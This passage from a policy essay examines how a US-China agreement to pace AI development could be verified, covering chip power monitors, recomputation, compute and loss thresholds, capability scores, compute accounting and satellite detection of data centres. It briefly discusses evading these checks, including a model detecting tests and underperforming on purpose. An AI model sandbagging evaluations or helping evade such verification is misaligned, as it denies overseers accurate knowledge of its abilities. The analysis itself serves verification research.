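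Earlier monitors, which learned from examples of training, did worse. Kimpson cites two that were right 97% and 98% of the time in ordinary conditions but missed much more when training was disguised in certain ways that were new to them. If a monitor learns from permitted work instead, its designers don't have to anticipate every disguise. But the verifier makes the initial recording on the operator's own chip, and if the operator contaminates it, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Testing the monitor on known training exposes only some of these failures.

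The experiment used one chip, a model of only 168 million weights, and no opponent who adapted to the monitor. It produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips and a monitor on each would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could respond only when many chips triggered alarms at once, as they would in a large training run, but someone would have to test how well that works. A verifier also can't tell from power measurements what a model is learning. The measurements are suited to checking a promise that certain chips will do no training, which could be part of an agreement to slow development.

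| Method | What it could show | State in late 2026 | What it asks of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | The declared data and code produced the declared weights | Published procedures and early pilots | Sending samples of secret records to a shared facility |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The same, in principle | Workable for small models and narrow statements | A great deal of extra computing, but no handover of secrets |
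| Chip security features | Which program and model a chip loaded | On sale, but doubtful against a determined state | Suitable chips, and trust in their maker |
| Network monitors | The record of traffic is complete | Designs and an early pilot | Devices on every outside cable and a guarded building |
| Power sensors | The chips did only the declared kind of work | Experiments on single chips and small models | Sensors on the chips and an honest initial recording |

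### How the main proposals combine these methods

Baker and colleagues arrange verification methods in six layers: chip features, network monitors, power and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance by itself, so a state that lost confidence in one could still rely on the others. They expect that it will be possible to evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

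The layers seem less independent than this suggests. Network monitors and power sensors both collect evidence that a trusted computer has to analyse, partly by rerunning declared work. Baker and colleagues say the network layer needs small clusters that both sides can secure, and that the sensor layer would probably need separate trusted clusters too. A state that found a way to corrupt these clusters would weaken both layers.

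That makes the jointly overseen data centre in Harack's work more important than its place in any list of methods suggests. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin School report led by Harack, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but still concludes that countries could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The report is more optimistic about a shared facility than Scher and Thiergart were, but its estimate depends on governments funding construction that they have not yet begun.

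The newest of these proposals, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, has both Chinese and Western authors and was published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, auditors and inspectors would belong to the first, recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs to the second, and monitors on chips and networks to the third. Shih and colleagues treat the three as complementary and note that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

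They also want the two countries to trust the research itself, which the more technical proposals cover less. If American engineers design, build and test a monitor and then offer it to China, Chinese officials will have to look for hidden functions in a finished product. The officials would know much more about the monitor if Chinese engineers had helped to choose the parts and attack the prototypes. This joint work could start before the two governments agree on any limits and would not require either to reveal a model.

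### What existed by late 2026

Two small companies are building pilots. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network monitors with DiFR, a method for checking whether a model produced the recorded answers. The company has not yet given results. The pilot checks models in use rather than in training, but the same method might help check the recorded attempts in reinforcement learning.

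Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a broader trial on 16 Nvidia H100 chips inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, what kind of work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute will try to defeat the system, using a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. One target is to estimate the amount of computation from power use to within 10%. The project is due to last 18 months.

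The separation between the builder and the attackers may be the trial's most useful feature, since a company has an incentive to go easy on its own monitor when testing it. Lucid does not consider the system strong enough for a treaty, and says that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

A status report by Amodo, also summarised by Lucid, found good progress on the algorithms but much less on everything else needed for a working system. Amodo graded the security of the recomputation servers, the installation of network monitors and the physical security of sites "not on track". Organised attempts to defeat recomputation had not begun. So the facility that most of these schemes rely on was among the least developed parts of the system.

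Software is further along, at least in simulation. *Fides*, an open-source testbed, simulates a monitor that commits to a record of a chip's activity and then reveals random samples. In one demonstration, a device hid one training step in each reporting period, and *Fides* caught it on the third of 15 checks. The activity data was artificial, so the result mainly confirms that the sampling arithmetic works as expected.

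The likely price of a full system is uncertain. The *System overview* draft argues that, to be politically acceptable, monitoring should cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising one plan for a verified agreement between the United States and China, put the price of the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars. Either government could afford that, and it is small compared with what the industry spends on chips. Time may be a tighter constraint than money, since Lucid's trial alone will take a year and a half and involves only two servers.

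### If the weights are already public

Parts of this would be easier for an open-weight developer, because anyone can hash its published model and compare the result with the last hash in its training record. If the two match, the record leads to the model that people use. A closed developer has to prove this separately, because it could show the verifier a record for one model and serve customers another. Its proof might use signed statements from its chips, or the shared facility might repeat a sample of the answers its service gave.

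The open-weight developer also has less to lose if the facility leaks, since its final weights are already public. For a closed developer, a facility holding its weights, even briefly, would be an obvious target for theft. One protection is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A large model's weights fill terabytes, so sending them over a slow connection would take years.

This protection does little for the secrets an open-weight developer still keeps. Its training data may include licensed text or users' conversations, and its logs and code contain the methods that distinguish it from its competitors. A training method may take only a page to describe, and even a slow connection could send that page out in seconds. Both kinds of developer would therefore want strict control over what the facility released, and both would need monitors to show that they had not trained other models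 in secret.

Moonshot says it kept material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training. Outsiders cannot confirm this from the weights, but recomputation could test it. If Moonshot had published hashes of its data and training record during training, a shared facility could search the data for the forbidden material, rerun a random sample of training segments to test whether Moonshot had really used that data, and release only the two results. The sample might still miss small amounts of hidden material. Moonshot could have published the hashes with almost no effort, even before any government had agreed to build the facility.

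## Can a limit on compute or capability be measured in the same way on both sides?

A limit that binds both countries needs a quantity that each can measure in the other's models. Current laws and proposals use four: the compute used in a training run, the pretraining loss, scores on capability tests, and the share of a company's chips used to improve its models. Published weights are of limited help in measuring the first three and no help with the fourth, so open-weight and closed developers would need much the same inspection.

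### Estimating compute from the weights

A rule of thumb puts training compute, C, at about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in use and D is the number of text fragments processed in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each fragment: two (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Published weights reveal N but not D.

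Moonshot published both figures for Kimi K2 in 2025: 32 billion weights in use and 15.5 trillion fragments, which gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Had it kept D secret, an outsider could still have asked how much text a run of 10^26 FLOP would need:

D = 10^26 / (6 × 32 × 10^9) ≈ 5.2 × 10^14

That is about 520 trillion fragments, or 34 times what Moonshot declared. A developer could reach that total by repeating text or generating more, but this would be a very odd way to train a model of that size. The weights alone therefore make it likely that K2's pretraining stayed under 10^26.

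The same reasoning is less conclusive for Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion weights per fragment. K3 would reach 10^26 FLOP with 160 trillion fragments and 10^25 with 16 trillion, only slightly more than Moonshot used for K2. An outsider who had only the weights could be fairly sure that K3's pretraining stayed below the higher limit, but couldn't tell whether it stayed below the lower one. It would be hard to estimate D from how well the model predicts text. Longer training improves prediction, but so do better data and better methods, and developers rarely disclose enough about either to separate the effects.

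The estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning, where the developer can run ten thousand attempts or ten billion without changing N. It leaves out the compute used by a teacher model as well. Suppose a model with a trillion weights in use writes 10 trillion fragments of training text for a student the size of K2. Writing each fragment takes about two operations per weight, so the teacher uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times the compute used to pretrain the student. Training the teacher takes further compute. An agreement could count all of this towards the student's total, but nobody could check that total from the student's weights.

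With a closed model, outsiders also have to guess N. They work backwards from the price and speed of the service, and their estimates vary widely. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, lowered his guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from about 650 billion weights in use to 450 billion, and halved his guess for the training hardware. Part of the difficulty is that chips do more operations per second when they store numbers less precisely, so the same hours on the same chips can give very different FLOP counts. A treaty limit would have to specify how to count these operations.

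### What is left of the 10^26 threshold

Nesov was revising those guesses because of a disclosure from Anthropic. On 4 December, its chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). According to backslashN, the company clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because "most" allows for larger models, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic's biggest ones used more. Even so, many outsiders had evidently overestimated Anthropic's compute.

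The main American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, according to a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. If so, a treaty that capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP could restrain very little, even if it were perfectly verified.

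The obvious response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has argued for 10^25 FLOP since June, while Sacks objects that this would burden smaller developers. A lower threshold would also be harder to verify, because smaller runs are easier to hide. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 32,000 chips, while one of 10^25 FLOP occupies only about 3,200. Inspectors and anyone estimating computing from a site's power use would have to look for much smaller facilities.

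backslashN describes the news as bad for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of them, Plan A, would publish advances in training methods, on the reasoning that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be under watch. If frontier models need less compute than its planners assumed, some unwatched clusters may be large enough. Nesov's answer is that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, another developer would still need 10^26 to match it. Those numbers are guesses, but they also show why the reassurance may not last. A further threefold improvement would bring the requirement down to about 3 × 10^25. Two governments that wanted a compute limit to track a fixed level of danger would have to keep lowering it, and agree each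 time on how far.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) warned that AI laws assumed capability would come from ever larger pretraining, when growing evidence suggested that pretraining might be stalling. The warning about the laws has held up well, but pretraining did not stall. It has improved quickly in 2026, partly through methods that need less compute for the same result, which is a reason to measure the model itself rather than the compute used to train it.

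### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation, which starts from the same probabilities as the tests for training data. Over a text of n fragments, the loss is

L = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first fragment that actually came next, and so on. Another name for it is log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

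On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses and proposed basing safety limits on them (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Under these "common limits", a developer whose models reached an agreed loss, or an agreed level on some other measure, would go no further until the understanding and monitoring of AI behaviour had passed a concrete milestone. One milestone might be a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's visible reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

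OpenAI may not be far from that range. Its released GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the faster rate and nearly a year and a half at the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the test text was short.

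Loss is an attractive measure because it reduces a broad range of abilities to one number, does not run out of hard questions as benchmarks do, and is available before the developer starts reinforcement learning. A loss limit also automatically accounts for better methods, which a compute limit cannot do.

Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss figures and three objections. One is that loss does not capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives figures reported by 凤凰网, with capability scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

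| Model | Pretraining loss, as its developer measured it | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. A verifier mostly needs to know a model's maximum ability, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss suggests only a minimum.

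The next objection is that loss is easy to make worse on purpose. A developer could change how it winds down pretraining, or add a second training objective, and get a worse loss with an equally good product. Customers never see the loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, short of deliberate sabotage, but Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, expects that a developer could raise it while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim may be right about companies that broadly trust each other. But a treaty between rivals has to account for sabotage, and in that case Kaplan and Stein-Perlman are more convincing.

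Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning. They might also move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the cap does not apply. Kaplan thinks this could be less safe and offers preliminary evidence. Among four recent Claude models with similar later training, those with larger base models misbehaved less in automated audits, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. The largest also seemed most aware that it was being tested, which may explain part of the difference. Regardless of its effect on safety, the shift would make verification harder, because reinforcement learning leaves fewer traces in the weights than pretraining does and is harder to rerun.

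### Can anyone compare two losses?

The two companies' losses in the table are on different scales. OpenAI measured its models on unpublished code of its own, and Anthropic used its own data and units. One cause of the difference is easy to correct by measuring loss per character. Anthropic's software cuts text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per fragment. Suppose one model's software cuts a 1,000-character passage into 200 fragments with an average loss of 0.9, and another's cuts it into 300 with an average loss of 0.6. Both models have a total loss of 180, or 0.18 per character, so they predict the passage equally well.

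Agreeing on the test text is harder. If the text is public, developers may train on it. If one side keeps it secret, the other has no reason to think it fair. Published weights offer a solution, because a model cannot have been trained on text written after its release. Testers in both countries could wait until the weights are published, choose new text together and run the same calculation. They would need to avoid text about recent events, which would put older models at a disadvantage.

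This measurement requires the base model, meaning the weights as they stood after pretraining. Moonshot published one for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek did so for V3, but OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models only in finished form. Measuring the finished model is a poor substitute because later training changes how a model predicts ordinary text. If a developer does publish a base model, an ancestry test can check whether the finished model came from it. Testers can also give the base model a little more ordinary training. A large, sudden improvement would suggest that someone had deliberately made its loss worse.

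A closed developer calculates and announces its own loss. Outsiders could in principle confirm the figure through a zero-knowledge proof such as zkLLMPoT, but so far that has worked only on models far smaller than those at the frontier. Until such proofs scale up, outsiders checking a loss limit could measure published base models themselves but would have to trust the developer or an auditor for the rest. Mowshowitz suggests tracking each company's own trend first and leaving comparisons between companies for later. That seems sensible for tracking progress, but a common limit requires figures that are comparable across companies.

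### Scores on capability tests

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model: a general capability score, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how far AI is speeding up AI research. The best-known general score is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. It estimates an ability C for every model and a difficulty B for every benchmark, so that the expected score is roughly

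1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − B)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Because all the benchmarks share one scale, the index can compare models that took different tests. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index covers both open and closed models. Kimi K3 scores 157.3 (90% confidence interval 154.7 to 159.7), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, scores 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4). Under a ceiling of 160, K3 would probably comply and Sol would probably be in breach, but the evidence against Sol would be too weak to support an accusation. The frontier on this index has risen by about 14 points a year, so an interval five points wide represents around four months of progress, and an agreed delay of a few months would fall within the margin of error.

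The choice of benchmarks and settings adds further error that the intervals may not include. Anthropic's version of the index agrees fairly well with Epoch's for older models, and GPT-4.5 scores 137 on one and 137.6 on the other. For Fable 5, Anthropic's version gives 169.9 and Epoch's gives 162.5, a gap equal to about half a year of progress. A likely reason is that few benchmarks are still hard for the best models. When a model scores near 100%, the curve in the formula is almost flat, so a large difference in ability barely changes the score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the index, lists this shortage and sensitivity to the tester's choice of benchmarks among the index's limitations.

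Two scores on the same index may come from tests run under different conditions. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the scores Anthropic gave for its own models and for OpenAI's came from different test configurations. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic used its best internal set-up for Claude and the public settings for OpenAI's models. A fair limit would require the same software around each model, the same number of attempts and the same spending on each task. It would also require equal access to the models. Testers can strip the safeguards from an open model and retrain it for the test, while a closed model behind its usual filters may refuse the questions that matter. The open model will then look more dangerous even if the two are equally capable. For the scores to be comparable, closed developers would have to supply a version without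 safeguards and allow some retraining on their own machines.

Deliberate underperformance is a separate problem, because a developer might train a model to fail certain tests, or the model might detect a test and underperform. A tester who has the weights can train the model briefly on solved examples. If an ability had been suppressed, the score is likely to jump, although slow improvement would not prove that nothing had been suppressed. Kaplan argues that general capability scores are harder to game than loss, because a company that makes its model look weak has either made a worse product or lied. This is quite persuasive for a published model, since testers and customers have the same file. A closed developer could give testers a weaker copy and either sell the stronger one or keep it to itself. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own index, while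 its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

Limits on narrower abilities may be easier to agree on, because the two sides can at least discuss the specific danger. But they would affect the two countries at different times. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the best open-weight model on its hacking index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A shared ceiling above today's scores would therefore bind the closed American laboratories first, and outsiders cannot test those laboratories' strongest models.

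### Counting all of a company's compute

Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on finished models because a company that stays below the ceiling can keep improving its methods. When the agreement ends, or a rival steals the methods, capability could rise very suddenly. The alternative is to limit the effort spent on improving models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published in November, proposes such a limit in detail.

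For every job on its chips, each company would log who started it, when, on what type of chip, and with which code, data or model. It would convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and sort the jobs by purpose using both AI and human judgment. The main category is capabilities research, which includes experiments, data generation, training and any internal use of AI that supports them. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities research. The company would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In one illustrative disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle. To slow down, a company might cut capabilities research to 20% and use most of the remaining compute to serve customers.

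Classification would probably cause the most arguments. Dean and Larsen admit they cannot crisply define capabilities research. They propose publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 other projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute were really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise it from the company's description. Other gaps include computing on machines outside the company's logs, and answers to customers that the company later uses as training data.

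Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. How much hidden compute that allows depends on the size of the company. If the 6% is a share of all compute, and a company has the equivalent of a million H100s, the error covers 60,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, these could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, more than Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models, in about seven weeks. Accounting with this margin could show that a company had moved most of its research chips to other work, but it could not rule out one secret frontier model.

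The same logs could also help check a promise to delay using a new frontier model for AI research. Dario Amodei has suggested that laboratories wait a set number of days. Since the logs would record which model each internal job used and when, an auditor could look for jobs that began too early, whereas no test on the weights could show when a job ran.

Open-weight and closed developers would both have to let an auditor into their records, so neither side's policy on weights would give it an obvious advantage. But the same percentage limit would allow more research at a company with more chips. An American company limited to using 20% of its million chips for capabilities research could use 200,000, while a Chinese company with 100,000 chips and no limit would use 66,000 if it devoted 66% of them. China would presumably want a limit on the absolute amount, and the United States a limit on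 the percentage.

Open-weight developers have another reason to dislike percentage limits. Other companies can run their published models for customers, and that computing appears in those companies' logs. A developer that published all its models might use only a few chips, nearly all for research, and immediately breach a limit of 20% on research's share of its computing. If it kept its next model closed, the customers' computing would return to its own logs and lower the percentage without changing its research.

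## What can each side see without the other's permission?

Published weights, audits, reruns and compute logs all depend on a developer agreeing to hand something over. Governments also monitor each other without permission, using their own tools, such as satellites, radars and stations that pick up the other side's radio signals. In arms control, these tools are called national technical means. Keeping weights secret does not hide a closed developer's data center from them, because the building still draws power and gives off heat.

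### Silos, telemetry and a radar in Siberia

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each country would check the other's compliance with its own national technical means rather than with inspectors on the other's territory. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and listening posts, and not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification. The promise about concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

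The SALT negotiators set limits that each side could check by satellite. The Interim Agreement counted launchers rather than missiles because a missile can be hidden in a building, while a silo is large, takes months to dig and cannot be moved. Satellites also could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so the SALT II treaty of 1979 counted by type. Once a side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted as holding a multiple-warhead missile. This overstated some totals, but neither side had to inspect the other's missiles.

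A missile's performance was harder to check. During test flights, missiles radioed measurements, known as telemetry, to their engineers, and American stations listened in. From the 1970s the Soviet Union encrypted a growing share of this telemetry. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification, so the two sides argued over which measurements were needed for verification. Soviet officials asked the Americans which ones they needed, but the Americans refused to say because the answer would have shown how much they could intercept. The argument lasted until the START treaty of 1991, which banned most encryption and required the two sides to exchange their telemetry recordings.

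The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, since one in the interior could help to run a missile defence. In mid-1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit that it broke the treaty until October 1989. The American case had rested mainly on the radar's location and the direction it faced, both of which were visible in a photograph.

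Silos and radars were large, slow to build and fixed in place, and hardly anything else looked like them. A big AI data centre is also slow to build and fixed in place, but it looks like many ordinary data centres.

### What a data centre looks like from above

Outside analysts already find AI data centres using images that anyone can buy. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that they look for cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories usually lack. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much power the computers use. This estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure about 80% of the time.

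According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing land for a campus in Inner Mongolia, China, in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI inferred that it was running partly from coloured smears over the cooling fans in images, which meant that the fans were turning. For a later building, it also noted the cars parked outside. By August 2026, the campus had about 170 megawatts for its computers and computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

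The number of chips is the weaker part of such an estimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that optical satellites cannot see indoors. Analysts therefore have to guess the type of chip from what the owner is likely to have bought. But the images are a useful check on what companies say. The same study found that company announcements about sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis did not match the construction visible from orbit.

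Thermal images can help show whether a site is in use. Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) describes a 3.5-metre-resolution image that shows heat around the cooling systems and substations of a large site in Texas. SatVu, which took the image, says it can take such images by day or night and that a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. The Texas site is a bitcoin mine, however, and chips give off heat whether they are mining bitcoin or training a model.

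Electricity records would give a steadier signal, because computers in constant use draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. But a foreign government would have to get these records from the utility or steal them. Power lines are easier to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that even public images show the lines that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as a large data centre. It suggests inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure none had become a data centre.

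### How big is a forbidden run?

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP and a developer wants to finish one secretly in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 working at 40% of its maximum speed does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so the developer needs

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

Scher and Thiergart put the power for 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which works out to 38 megawatts for this run. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 150 megawatts for the same number of chips, or 43 for this run, so 40 is a fair round number. The table compares that figure with some other sites, using Epoch AI's estimates for the two named ones.

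| Site | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, the largest known | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 |
| Average American cryptocurrency mine | 75 | – |
| The forbidden run | about 40 | 29,000 |
| Smallest site that satellites find reliably | about 10 | 10,000 |

The run needs about 3% of the power of Colossus 2, but that would still take a fairly large data centre by ordinary standards. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though this probably undercounts those in China. An intelligence service could examine that many one by one.

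The last row of the table is also from Koopmanschap and Barten, who work out how visible a site is at each size. A site with 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs the sort of cooling towers found on much larger buildings. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower and only 3% of smaller ones do, so the site would stand out. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 would fit in a shipping container. An automatic classifier of satellite images had a similar cutoff, recognising every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missing all four smaller ones. The estimate of the smallest detectable site relies on this single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller ones.

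On these figures, satellites would probably find the 40-megawatt site if nobody had tried to hide it. But the margin is thin, because a developer willing to wait a year could do the run with about 8,000 chips and 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart stress that developers are learning to spread one run over many data centres, and ten sites of 2,900 chips would each need only 4 megawatts. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, one such site would be enough to reach it.

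### If someone is trying to hide it

Deliberate concealment makes this harder. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list obvious ways to hide a data centre, such as building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water or putting the computers inside a power plant. The last seems especially hard for a verifier to detect, because a big smelter or power station handles hundreds of megawatts and another 40 megawatts would hardly change how it looked. Some data centres are hard to assess from outside even when nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, though one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

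Teague and colleagues studied the sea floor as a hiding place and think it comparatively unlikely. Seawater would carry off the heat, and thermal satellites would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. But large clusters break down often. Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and technicians could not easily reach a faulty cable inside a sealed undersea capsule. Construction would also be hard to hide, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and they broadcast their positions.

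Published estimates of how much compute could stay hidden vary considerably. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but would not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000. The run in the example falls within that range. In a passage quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, estimates that China could divert chips amounting to between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and diverts the chips competently, and that the United States carries out the plan competently.

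The median in that estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has. The estimate is for a future with far more computing than today, and it leaves out the chance that somebody finds the project later. If the same shares applied to the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, the hidden stock would be between about 20,000 and 280,000 chips, and most of that range would be enough for the forbidden run.

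These estimates don't cover how soon anyone would notice. Horinger took 20 months from the first clearing of land to the first working building, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives under two years for the fastest of the largest sites. If an intelligence service had a 10% chance each month of spotting a suspicious site, it would have an 88% chance of spotting it during 20 months of construction, but only about a 30% chance during a 100-day training run in an existing building. The 10% is invented, but the comparison suggests that new construction is easier to catch and that a cheat would prefer to convert an old factory. Six years of argument over Krasnoyarsk did little harm because the radar never went into operation, but a model would be finished, and perhaps in use, long before such a long dispute ended.

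### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because many small sites can work together as one and only a few companies can make the chips. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. The special memory they need comes almost entirely from three firms, two in South Korea and one in the United States. Sales records, customs data and large payments can show where chips went. Baker and colleagues add the suppliers of everything else in a data centre, from cooling plant to cabling, as another source of evidence.

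Outsiders were able to detect and measure Huawei's chip smuggling, but only after Huawei had the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that the company obtained more than 2.9 million of the main silicon pieces for its AI chips from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company. They expect that more work would trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could do more than 30 of the example runs at once.

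These gaps matter less for chips not yet made. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, the unexplained stock would slowly go out of date, and a cheating side would have only the untracked chips it had at the start. Such tracking depends on the factories, and as China makes more of its own chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands hold fewer of the records. Outsiders can still estimate Huawei's output from its supply of memory, as Epoch AI does, but an estimate of total production is too imprecise to reveal that 29,000 chips are missing.

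Outsiders also can't easily see how many chips a company rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that researchers know fairly well how many chips China makes and buys, but not how much computing Chinese companies rent from cloud providers abroad. If the providers keep a total, they have not published it. The US government could in principle require American providers to disclose this figure, but the Chinese government has no such power over the companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic.

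### Purchases, people and spies

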